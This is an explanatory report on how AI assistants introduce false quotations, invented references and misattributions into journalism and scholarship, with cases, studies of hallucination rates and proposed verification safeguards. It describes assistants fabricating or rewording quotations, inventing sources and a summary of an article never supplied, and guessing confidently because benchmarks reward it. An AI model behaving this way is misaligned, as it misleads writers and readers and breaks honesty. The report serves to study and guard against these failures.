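In both the Danish report and the Poilievre speech, the false version was more emphatic than the real one. Vandermeersch wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes", in a passage excerpted by Briefly's *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*. Real people hedge and digress, so if writers pick the liveliest lines from a summary, sentences that an assistant has sharpened are more likely to reach print than those it has copied faithfully. A summary with a low error rate overall could then have a higher one among the quotations a writer uses. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

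### Five rounds of editing

Ordinary editing does not reliably catch these errors, as Steven Rosenbaum discovered with *The Future of Truth*, his book about AI's effects on truth. Five days after it came out in May 2026, New York Times reporter Benjamin Mullin called him to ask about the source of a quotation from an anonymous defence researcher. The Times then reported that the book contained made-up and misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum at first acknowledged "a handful", according to NextDraft's *Error Quotes* (2026). He later gave the count as 26 quotations that did not hold up, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

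Rosenbaum's manuscript had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He recalls that the crude errors, such as dead links and quotations with no source, were easy to catch, but some errors that read cleanly survived. One was a remark attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she never made.

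Rosenbaum believes that AI altered some quotations while he was editing the book. If so, the errors entered later than in the other cases, and those quotations could have been correct when they first went into the manuscript. This is plausible, because an assistant asked to polish a chapter may reword the quotations along with everything else. It is also a convenient explanation for an author, since it implies that the original research was sound. Comparing the manuscript's drafts would show how many of the 26 quotations were altered in editing and how many were false from the start.

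Editors mostly look for passages that are unclear, badly argued or implausible, and a convincing false quotation is none of these. A sixth round of the same kind of editing would probably have missed most of the 26 too. To catch them, somebody has to open each source and compare the words, which is tedious in a book with more than 400 citations.

In all these cases, people outside the editing process exposed the errors: a misquoted blogger, a freelance journalist, a newspaper reader and reporters at two other papers. Most could do so because the supposed sources were public. When a false quotation is attributed to a private interview, the person quoted may be the only one who can recognise it, and they may never see the article. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent quotations attributed to published material.

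### How often assistants misquote

These cases show how the errors happen but not how often, because nobody counts the quotations that AI tools get right. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) ran the experiment closest to a reporter's work. They collected 300 documents about the American legal battle over banning TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about these documents.

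The team asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. They asked each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. This produced 15 responses each from Gemini and NotebookLM and 10 from ChatGPT. One researcher then checked every sentence.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The paper's results section lists 15 responses from ChatGPT and 10 from Gemini, but its methods section lists the reverse. The results section is probably wrong, because the paper's other figures imply a total of 36 hallucinations, which fits only the counts in the methods section. The discrepancy doesn't change the 40% rates for ChatGPT and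 Gemini.

The sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence. NotebookLM gave two faulty responses out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. If all three tools were equally reliable, a difference this large would still appear about 15% of the time. The team describes the results as directional.

Several hallucinations included fabricated quotations, but most were overconfident descriptions of the sources. For example, an assistant might say an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. Assistants also restated attributed opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok from a hearing. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift". It can lead to a false quotation later, when a writer wants to name the speaker and has to guess who it was.

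The 30% is a share of responses, so we can infer little from it about how many individual quotations were wrong. A BBC test from early 2025 did count quotations. The BBC asked AI assistants 100 questions about the news and had them use BBC articles as sources. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to those articles, 13% were altered or missing from the article cited, according to DataEthics.eu's *chatbots fake it no matter what*. The models in both tests are now old, and newer ones may well quote more accurately.

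Newer research tends to test whether models can identify who wrote a quotation, rather than whether they can copy one accurately. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models who had written each of thousands of quotations. On one of the paper's two sets of quotations, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, named the right author only about 25–27% of the time. The models had no sources to consult and their reasoning modes were off, so an assistant with web search should do much better. This is a good reason not to trust a model's memory for who said something, but it does not show how accurately a model copies from a document it has been given. No published test seems to measure that for the leading models of late 2026.

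### Copying and matching

Software can prevent a model from rewording quotations by not letting it write them. A program numbers the sentences in the source, the model returns only the numbers of the sentences to quote, such as 41 to 42, and the program copies those sentences into the text. The model can still choose an irrelevant passage.

This method, often called span extraction, also copies mistakes in the source, such as a misheard word in an automatic transcript. It protects the quotation only until somebody runs the text through an assistant again. An editing program can prevent the kind of damage Rosenbaum describes by replacing each quotation with a placeholder before the chapter goes to the assistant and restoring the original words afterwards. Neither measure helps a reporter who cannot use the extraction tool. Edwards wanted verbatim passages but ended up with text from a general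 chatbot because his first tool would not process the post.

Another approach is to let the model write freely and then check its quotations. A program searches the source for an exact match to each passage in quotation marks, ignoring trivial differences such as line breaks and curly versus straight quotation marks. This would have caught the false Shambaugh quotation. But the check also flags legitimate changes, such as an ellipsis, a bracketed word or a translation, and writers who get many false alarms may stop reading them.

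A looser match allows for small differences but can also let serious ones through. Berlingske's misquotation of the advisers' report has 19 words in Danish, and all 19 appear in the report in the same order. A program that scored the share of quoted words found in the source would give it 100%. Comparing it with the full 24-word original passage, including the missing clause, would give 79%. Even this stricter method would give 95% if a 20-word sentence lost only the word "not". It is safer to require an exact match and have a person approve each exception.

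The program must also search the original. Searching the assistant's summary would only confirm that the writer had copied it correctly. The false Poilievre quotation, for example, would have matched the supposed transcript. If a speech exists only as video, somebody first has to make a reliable transcript or listen to the passage.

Hagar and colleagues recommend that assistants attach a passage marker to every claim. For a quotation, this could be a page, a paragraph or a time in a recording, so that an editor can check it in seconds. The model can invent a location as easily as a quotation, so the program should find the location by matching the quotation against the source. Even a correct link helps only if somebody opens it. The Times reporter had links to a video of a speech, and two of NotebookLM's 15 responses contained hallucinations despite its citations.

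Berlingske needed a simpler safeguard against invented professors. Before passing on a request to summarise an article, a program can check that the article is attached and stop if it isn't. The model can also tell the user that it has received nothing to summarise. A partial source is harder to detect. A paywalled page may yield only its first paragraph, and a size limit may cut off the second half of a long report. A test for an empty file would miss both problems. It would help if the assistant reported how many words it had received and quoted the first and last lines.

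Newsrooms can also avoid invented quotations by barring reporters from using AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, as Ars Technica's revised rules now do. This takes away a useful way of finding passages in long documents, and it depends on reporters following the rule even when they are ill or in a hurry.

### Real words in the wrong place

A string match shows that a document contains certain words, but not who said them. Judges quote arguments they are about to reject, and news articles quote several people in turn, often identifying them only as "he" or "she". If an assistant attributes a lawyer's words to the judge, the quotation will still pass the test.

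In 2026, *Science* magazine removed an article after finding that its author had impersonated an established journalist. Two of the article's quotations had appeared in earlier stories by other writers. A search of published text would have found those quotations, and a careless checker could have taken the match as confirmation.

Hagar and colleagues suggest that tools keep the speaker's name attached to a statement through every step. This is fairly easy with a transcript that labels its speakers, but harder with an article, where the software has to work out whom each pronoun refers to. Models may also omit a name they were given. When Berman and colleagues asked models to summarise the context of a quotation, the models often left out the author, even though the name was in the material supplied with the question.

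A selective quotation can also pass a matching check. Berlingske could have written that purification, according to the advisers, "must become very cheap" before it would be preferable to a ban. Those words are consecutive in the Danish original, so they would pass even an exact match, and the attribution would be correct. But the quotation would omit the uncertainty about both estimates, which comes immediately before the quoted words. A tool can display the sentences around each quotation, but an editor has to read them and decide whether the cut is fair.

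## Invented references and unmarked guesses

Edwards, Vandermeersch and Rosenbaum all started from real documents. A writer can also ask an assistant for a book, a study or a court case without supplying any source, and it may name one that does not exist.

### Why invented references look real

An academic reference gives surnames, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers, nearly always in the same order, and a model trained on millions of them reproduces that pattern easily. It also learns which scholars write about which subjects and how their titles tend to sound. But the details of a particular paper may have appeared in its training text only once or twice, or never. The model can therefore produce a convincing reference even when it has very little information to base it on.

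In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three assistants, none using web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each named a different dissertation from a different university. All three sounded like work in machine learning, but none had the right title or year.

There is a statistical reason for this. A model that has learned how English spelling works can spell words it has rarely seen, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it with the next person's. Kalai and Vempala (2023) worked out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that after the first stage of training, when a model has only practised prediction, its error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about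 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of facts that appear only once matters because it indicates how many never appear. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that there are many they haven't seen. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that statements it rates as 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Training on prediction pushes models towards calibration.

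According to the 2025 paper, a model's error rate when it writes its own statements will be at least roughly twice its error rate when it judges a mixture of half true and half false statements. This is a serious problem for references because a study has a practically unlimited number of plausible wrong titles, whereas a birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives. A model that can't recognise the real title will hardly ever produce it by chance.

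Kalai and colleagues don't think finished assistants have to hallucinate. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training can also teach a language model to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

### When guessing pays

Most of the standard tests developers use to compare models discourage them from declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on these tests by guessing. The researchers compare this to a student bluffing in an exam.

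They suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p:

Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has 60% confidence in a study's title, its expected score for naming it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If there were no penalty for wrong answers, it should answer in both cases.

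A sensible threshold for references would be much higher than 0.75. At t = 0.99, one false reference cancels out 99 correct ones, which may be about right for a court case cited in a government report.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering, because the right level of caution is otherwise unclear. A writer could similarly ask an assistant to give only references it is sure of, but this may not be enough. When Kalai and colleagues told the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

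Kalai and colleagues show convincingly that most tests reward guessing. Their scoring argument explains less well why any given model guesses, since they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. However, current models differ so much in how often they guess that their developers' choices must matter a great deal.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, made the same complaint about scoring when it launched its own test of factual recall. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives a model a point for a right answer, deducts a point for a wrong one and deducts nothing for declining. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, t is 0.5.

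The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

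These are shares of the questions that were not answered correctly. Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly. It got 11% of the other 42 wrong, or about 5, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 37.

Since the net score is simply right answers minus wrong ones, the missing figures for most models follow from the published ones. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis says only that its accuracy is second to that of Claude Fable 5.2, so its row gives a range:

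| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

Fable has the best net score because it answers the most questions correctly, even though it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the rest. A harsher penalty would change the ranking. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points and the models' answers stayed the same, Fable would score about 43 and Carbon about 44. At 9 points, Carbon would score 16 and Fable −29. A writer who wants as many leads as possible might reasonably choose Fable, but one who will publish the answers unchecked would be better off with Carbon or Argon. Checking the answers would be better still.

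A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has a rate of 8%. The rate also depends on settings. Carbon's falls from 11% to 4% at medium instead of high reasoning effort. The rate can also change quickly between successive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis must be measuring different things, so a hallucination rate means little unless its publisher explains what it is a percentage of.

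AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall. An assistant that can search the web should invent fewer references than these rates suggest, if it searches and finds the relevant work.

### A reading list, a consultancy report and a journal article

The summer reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer is the simplest case, because a reading list is useless if the books don't exist. Anybody could have exposed the invented titles by looking them up in a library catalogue. Marco Buscaglia, who compiled the list, called it "a really bad error on my part", and King Features, which supplied it, stopped working with him. According to Tobitt, the Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and now requires licensed material to meet the paper's editorial standards.

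In a report to a government, references are meant to show that the advice rests on evidence. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a report on welfare compliance and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, then alerted the media that the report cited papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment, as Newsday (2025) reported. In an email, a department official told Deloitte to check every reference and asked for a "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be verified.

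Deloitte's revised version appeared in October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted three nonexistent academic papers among the original's references but found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen references and footnotes. Deloitte also disclosed in the new version that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte agreed to a partial refund but maintained that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

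That may be true, but it is not very reassuring. If a conclusion still holds without its references, either other evidence supports it or it never depended on them, and a government that paid for the report would want to know which.

The third case shows how invented references can be added to an argument after it has been written. In March 2026, two weeks after *Disability Studies Quarterly* published an issue, a reader told the editors that an article in it credited the reader with a paper they had never written. Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch (2026) explain in *Editors' Introduction* that they then checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. All six had entered the article after the first round of peer review. The author confirmed using AI to generate references to bolster the citations.

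A request like this implies that suitable studies exist, so a model may invent them, much as Berlingske's AI tool summarised an article it had never received. The false citations also came too late for the first reviewers to see, which made the problem worse.

The editors retracted the article and wrote to the scholars whose names it had misused. One of those scholars, Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the editor's email in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) and said she suspected that most hallucinated citations are never discovered.

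Journal editors can make the same mistake. An editorial in a higher education journal credited nonexistent papers to two American researchers, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. One of the researchers said he had never submitted an article to the journal in question.

### False references in medical journals

In the largest count so far, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

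CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes software that looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared that record with the details in the paper. It then searched for suspicious references in four large indexes of research: PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them listed the work, the software classed the reference as fabricated. If the work existed under a different identifier, the software counted the reference only as an error.

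The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The typical affected paper has only one or two, although HealthDay quotes Topaz describing a paper with 18 fake references out of 30. A reader who spot-checks a few references in each paper will probably miss most of the fake ones.

Three reviewers checked a sample of the references that the software had flagged and found that 91% were fabricated, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The other 9% probably do not explain the increase. If the software wrongly flags references at a steady rate, those errors make up a larger share of the small count for 2023 than of the later counts, so the real increase is steeper than the counts show.

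The team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. The team also left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and a completely invented reference seems less likely to have one. The true number of fabrications is therefore probably higher. A separate analysis by the journal *Nature* suggested that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026).

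AI is the most likely explanation for most of the rise in fabricated references, though the audit can't show that AI caused it. Fabrication rose most sharply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as other possible causes, but paper mills can use the same tools.

### Checking that a reference exists and supports the claim

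A program can do most of the checking of whether a reference exists. It searches the relevant indexes for the title and compares the authors, year and publication with those in the draft. The comparison matters because a model can attach a real identifier to an invented paper. *Disability Studies Quarterly* now requires a DOI link, a permanent link to a publication's record, for every citation that has one. This will make its copy-editors' work much faster.

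Failing to find a work does not prove that somebody invented it. Old books, local court rulings and government reports are often missing from indexes. A writer who cites one of these should provide the document, or at least say where they read it.

Asking an assistant to check its references works only if it looks them up. An author whose paper cited a nonexistent article by a Retraction Watch cofounder said he had asked ChatGPT to make sure there were no problems with the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. If an invented title was plausible enough for a model to generate, the same model may well accept it when asked to check.

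A real reference may not support the claim it is cited for. The study may have examined a different population, or found the opposite of what the article claims. To check, somebody has to open it and find the relevant passage. An assistant can help by pointing to the sentence it relied on, but many systems aren't that precise. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with sources. The systems cited whole documents in 43% of the papers, paragraphs in 40%, and single sentences in only 12%.

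It also matters whether the search for sources comes before or after the writing. Most of the systems that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed find documents first, so they can base the text on the evidence. Others write first and then search for sources that match, much as the author in *Disability Studies Quarterly* did. Searching afterwards can turn up real works, but it tempts the writer to accept anything on the right subject. A writer who finds nothing should consider whether the claim is true, as well as whether to drop the footnote.

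### How doubt disappears from a draft

Suppose an assistant tells a reporter, "I think a 2019 study found this, but I can't confirm it." The reporter copies "a 2019 study found" into a draft and leaves out the doubt. The editor then can't tell this claim from the ones the reporter has checked.

Doubts written into the draft itself don't last much longer. News writing has good ways to report a source's uncertainty, such as "police believe" or "early estimates suggest", but no way to report an AI assistant's. An editor who finds "the study appears to have been published in 2019" will probably think the sentence is clumsy and change it to "the study, published in 2019".

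The editor is right that the sentence shouldn't be printed as it stands, but somebody first has to check when the study was published. Editors should usually keep a source's doubt, because it is part of what the source said. Berlingske misrepresented its economic advisers by cutting the uncertainty from their sentence. When an assistant doubts its own recall, somebody needs to check the claim, and the draft should keep the doubt until they have. If the draft expresses both kinds of doubt with "may" or "appears to", an editor can't tell which is which.

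### Gaps, lists and confidence statements

An assistant can make its doubts easier to spot by keeping them out of the prose. It can leave a bracketed gap in place of a doubtful detail, list the unchecked claims separately, or say how confident it is in each one.

| Method | Example | If nobody acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed gap | "The Federal Court has ruled that [case needed]" | The gap is visible in print, but nothing false is |
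| Separate list | "Not checked: the case in paragraph 4" | The claim is published without its warning |
| Confidence statement | "About 70% sure of this case" | The claim is published, and the statement cut |

Journalists already leave gaps in their drafts, often marked "TK" for "to come". Gaps work well for references because the assistant doesn't write a doubtful title that someone could mistake for a real one. A gap also leaves out a guess that might have been a useful lead, but the assistant can offer that guess in the conversation, where the writer can search for it. Gaps are less practical when the assistant doubts a whole paragraph.

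A separate list keeps the draft readable and gives the editor a checklist, but it is easily lost when the writer copies the article into the publishing system. Schreieder and colleagues make the related point that placing each citation directly after its claim lets readers verify claims one at a time. It is probably best to use gaps for missing facts and a list for the rest, with each item quoting the sentence it concerns.

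A percentage is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. In OpenAI's 2023 results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4 is now very old, and these results concern the probabilities inside the model. An assistant generates the phrase "70% sure" the same way it generates any other text, and the figure may not match the internal probability.

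Whether a current model answers or declines is a fairly good sign of its confidence. Setting aside partial answers, the AA-Omniscience figures imply that Gemini 4 Argon was right about 96% of the time when it answered, though it answered only about half the questions. The equivalent figures were 93% for Carbon, 87% for Fable and 79% for Opus 5.5. On questions this hard, roughly one in 25 of even Argon's references would be false, so references need checking even when the model expresses no doubt about them.

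No published experiment seems to have tested whether editors act on doubts that an assistant marks in a news draft. Journalists' responses to other warnings are not encouraging. Vandermeersch left AI-generated quotations uncorrected after noticing them, and the New York Times reporter had a link to Poilievre's speech. But neither was responding to a clearly marked gap, which would have been harder to overlook.

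### Keeping the flags few enough to read

One objection is that writers will ignore the flags if there are too many. Suppose an article makes 40 factual claims, two of them false, and the assistant flags 30. Even if the 30 include both false claims, the writer makes 14 useless checks for every useful one. After a few articles like this, most writers would delete the flags unread.

One way to cut the number is to compare the time a check takes with the time an error would take to fix. If looking something up takes c minutes, a mistake takes L minutes to fix and the claim has a probability p of being true, the check is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. A reference might take two minutes to look up, while a false one might take a newsroom five hours of apologies and corrections. The check is then worthwhile unless p is above 99.3%, which is higher than the accuracy any model in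 the table achieved on the questions it answered.

The assistant's confidence therefore hardly matters for references, and it would be simpler to look up every one the writer did not supply. Software can do this before anybody sees the draft, so the assistant needs to flag only the works the software could not find. The assistant can also compare names and figures with the documents the writer provided and flag only those that don't match. In the example, these checks might reduce 30 flags to about five. A vague description that would do little harm if it were wrong doesn't need a flag.

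Flags are also more useful when they include the specific problem. An editor can act on "No record of this judgment in the court's database", but not on a general warning that AI can make mistakes. A newsroom could record how often each type of flag is justified and drop the types that almost never are.

Even accurate flags don't guarantee that anyone will act. About nine in ten of the references Topaz's software flagged were fabricated, yet 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, Topaz told ThePrint. Correcting a published paper is slow and embarrassing, and the person who finds the fault usually has no power to fix it. Before publication, the writer can fix it in minutes. A publishing system could block any article that contains a bracketed gap, although a writer in a hurry could still fill the gap with a guess.

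## What a byline tells readers when AI wrote the text

An article can pass every one of these checks and still have the wrong name at the top, like the impostor's article in *Science*. In June 2026, *Science* published a story about how the heartbeat affects the brain under the byline Caroline Williams. Williams is an established freelance journalist in Britain who had nothing to do with the story. The impostor had taken her name and passed off her published work as their own, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026). *Science* removed the story three months later, although its facts were accurate.

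Readers expect more from a bylined article than accurate facts. They usually assume that the person named exists, did the reporting, wrote the words and will answer for mistakes. For an opinion article, they also assume that the person holds the opinion.

Newspapers have never lived up to all of these assumptions. Editors rewrite reporters' paragraphs, and some writers use pen names. George Orwell's real name was Eric Blair, but Blair had been to the places he described, held the opinions and could defend them, so readers who thought the name was real were wrong about very little. With an AI assistant, anyone can produce, with little effort, an article for which at most two of the assumptions hold.

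### Authors who do not exist

Futurism found that one of Sports Illustrated's product reviewers, Drew Ortiz, had a biography about a life spent outdoors and a portrait for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher said that its contractor, AdVon Commerce, had let writers use pen names to protect their privacy. Even if real people wrote the reviews, as AdVon maintained, the profile went beyond a pen name by giving readers invented reasons to trust Ortiz's advice on outdoor equipment.

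In 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelancer who appears not to exist. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, later admitted that it had published an AI-written column by another fake author. Its editors suspected nothing until they received an invoice that did not match the author's name, and Wired caught Blanchard the same way, according to Tobitt.

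It makes sense that payment exposed both of them. A model can supply a pitch, a biography and an article, but an accounts department needs a name that matches a bank account. This check only catches people who want money. Someone promoting a product or a government could offer the article for free, and many publications probably wouldn't check who wrote it.

If nobody reported a story, its subject may also be fictional. Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine Dispatch, told Press Gazette that Blanchard had pitched him a story about a former mining town in Colorado called Gravemont, which does not exist.

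### A real person's name

The impostor who posed as Caroline Williams had the benefit of the real Williams's reputation, which an invented author would have lacked. The impostor dealt with *Science*, and with the people interviewed for the story, only by email. "We were conned," John Travis, the magazine's managing news editor, told the Columbia Journalism Review. After the fraud came to light, the AI detector Pangram indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and the first draft.

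The impostor was caught because they pitched to too many magazines. Editors at several science magazines told the real Williams about suspicious emails, and she posted a warning on LinkedIn, which an editor at *Science* saw in mid-September. Another magazine, Undark, had rejected the impostor's pitch only because the idea wasn't a good fit.

Williams now wonders how many editors have her on a mental list of people to avoid. Newcomers may also suffer. Brendan Maher, the features editor of *Nature*, said he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him.

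Impersonating a writer used to require someone who could write well enough for *Science*, but AI assistants make that requirement much easier to meet. Editors can still easily stop this kind of fraud by contacting the named writer at an address they have found themselves, such as one on the writer's own website.

### Real reporters and machine-drafted news

Cris Tolomia is the named author of nearly all the daily stories on the business site Quartz. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that Tolomia published at least 52 stories on October 8, 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to drug research. Waugh puts the total at around 20,000 words a day, which over an eight-hour day is an article of nearly 400 words every nine minutes.

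Tolomia's output is unusually high even among heavy users of AI. Landymore reports in *Trickle Down Slop-onomics* that Nick Lichtenberg, the Fortune editor whose method the first section described, produced 600 stories in six months. That is about 23 a week, and Tolomia published more than twice that many in one day.

Tolomia appears to be a real person with a background in digital marketing. But most of the stories rewrite other sources, and nine minutes is barely enough to read a source and a draft, let alone compare them carefully. Quartz gives no biography or email address for Tolomia, so a reader who finds a mistake cannot ask the named author about it. An institutional byline with a note on how Quartz makes these stories would be more informative.

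The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its own journalists' stories for different audiences. McClatchy says the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used the tool for an article on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026).

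The reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the error. The Bee removed the sentence without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, gave a milder account, saying an editor had thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement about an alleged assault.

A McClatchy labour negotiator had told the Bee's union that the tool would leave journalists more time for original reporting. The Columbia Journalism Review argues that the tool has instead given them the new job of checking machine-written copy for errors they would never have made. These reporters did the reporting and are expected to answer for mistakes, but they did not choose the words.

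In October 2026, unionised journalists at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, withheld their bylines for 14 days (Editor and Publisher, *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*, 2026). They were objecting to DeeperDive, a chatbot that the papers' owner, USA Today Co., was adding to pages with their stories, rather than to AI-drafted articles. Tawney Beans, who chairs the Akron union unit, said the chatbot's summaries "don't meet our standards as reporters". Readers could easily think that the reporter named at the top of a page also stands behind the summary below, even if the reporter has never seen it.

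### Three signed opinion articles

In an opinion article, the author's identity and sincerity matter more than who did the reporting. In 2026, three newspapers discovered that well-known contributors had used AI on articles that plainly expressed the contributors' own views.

| Author | Newspaper | Reported use of AI | Newspaper's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cath Ellis, professor at Western Sydney University | Sydney Morning Herald | Summarised 40,000 words of her own material and helped with first drafts | Removed the article |
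| Ricardo Hausmann, professor at Harvard | Financial Times | Condensed his longer draft | Added a note |
| Stanley Druckenmiller, billionaire investor | Wall Street Journal | Helped write the article, with him rejecting many suggestions | Defended the article and added no note |

Ellis had urged students not to hand their thinking to technology. Her university said that the article drew on over a decade of her work and that using Microsoft's Copilot on her own material was appropriate. According to InternetUA's *Подвійні стандарти* (2026), the university also said that a detector can find AI use but cannot determine whether it was justified. That is true, but Herald editor Jordan Baker's complaint was that neither Ellis nor the university had told the paper about her use of Copilot.

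Hausmann's article criticised President Trump's tariffs. Readers complained in the comments that it sounded like AI, and the Financial Times added its note three days after publication, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article*. Drezner (2026) points out in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* that Hausmann had been working on the article's central idea for more than 20 years. Drezner also repeats a question from Ren LaForme of Poynter, a journalism institute, about how different condensing a whole column with AI is from using it to cut 200 words.

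The difference is partly one of scale, since every cut requires deciding what to keep. An author who wrote the full version is well placed to notice if a shorter one has lost something important. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, suggests that authors should disclose condensing only when it alters the substance. This rule is sensible for readers, but it depends on the author comparing the two versions.

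Stanley Druckenmiller's *Wall Street Journal* op-ed criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he had once mentored, for intervening in the bond market. The economist Claudia Sahm posted a result from the AI detector Pangram that labelled 100% of the text AI. Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI" but denied that it had written the whole thing, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. Both claims could be true, because Pangram analyses only the wording, and Druckenmiller could have rejected many of a model's suggestions while using its phrasing throughout.

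Druckenmiller was treated more leniently than Hausmann, and both Drezner and Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, see a double standard. This is partly because the newspapers had different rules. The Financial Times and the Herald prohibit AI writing, while the Journal said Druckenmiller had not violated its policies. People may also expect more of professors because they teach students to write. Neither reason makes Hausmann's use of AI more deceptive to readers than Druckenmiller's, and Hausmann relied on it less, according to the published accounts.

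### The comparison with ghostwriters

Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, made the fullest case for publishing Druckenmiller's article without a label. In a column that Roush (2026) quotes at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, he forbade his own staff to let AI draft anything, but argued that outside contributors are not professional writers. He wrote that politicians and chief executives already use speechwriters and asked, "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" He suspected that Druckenmiller's human staff had helped with earlier articles.

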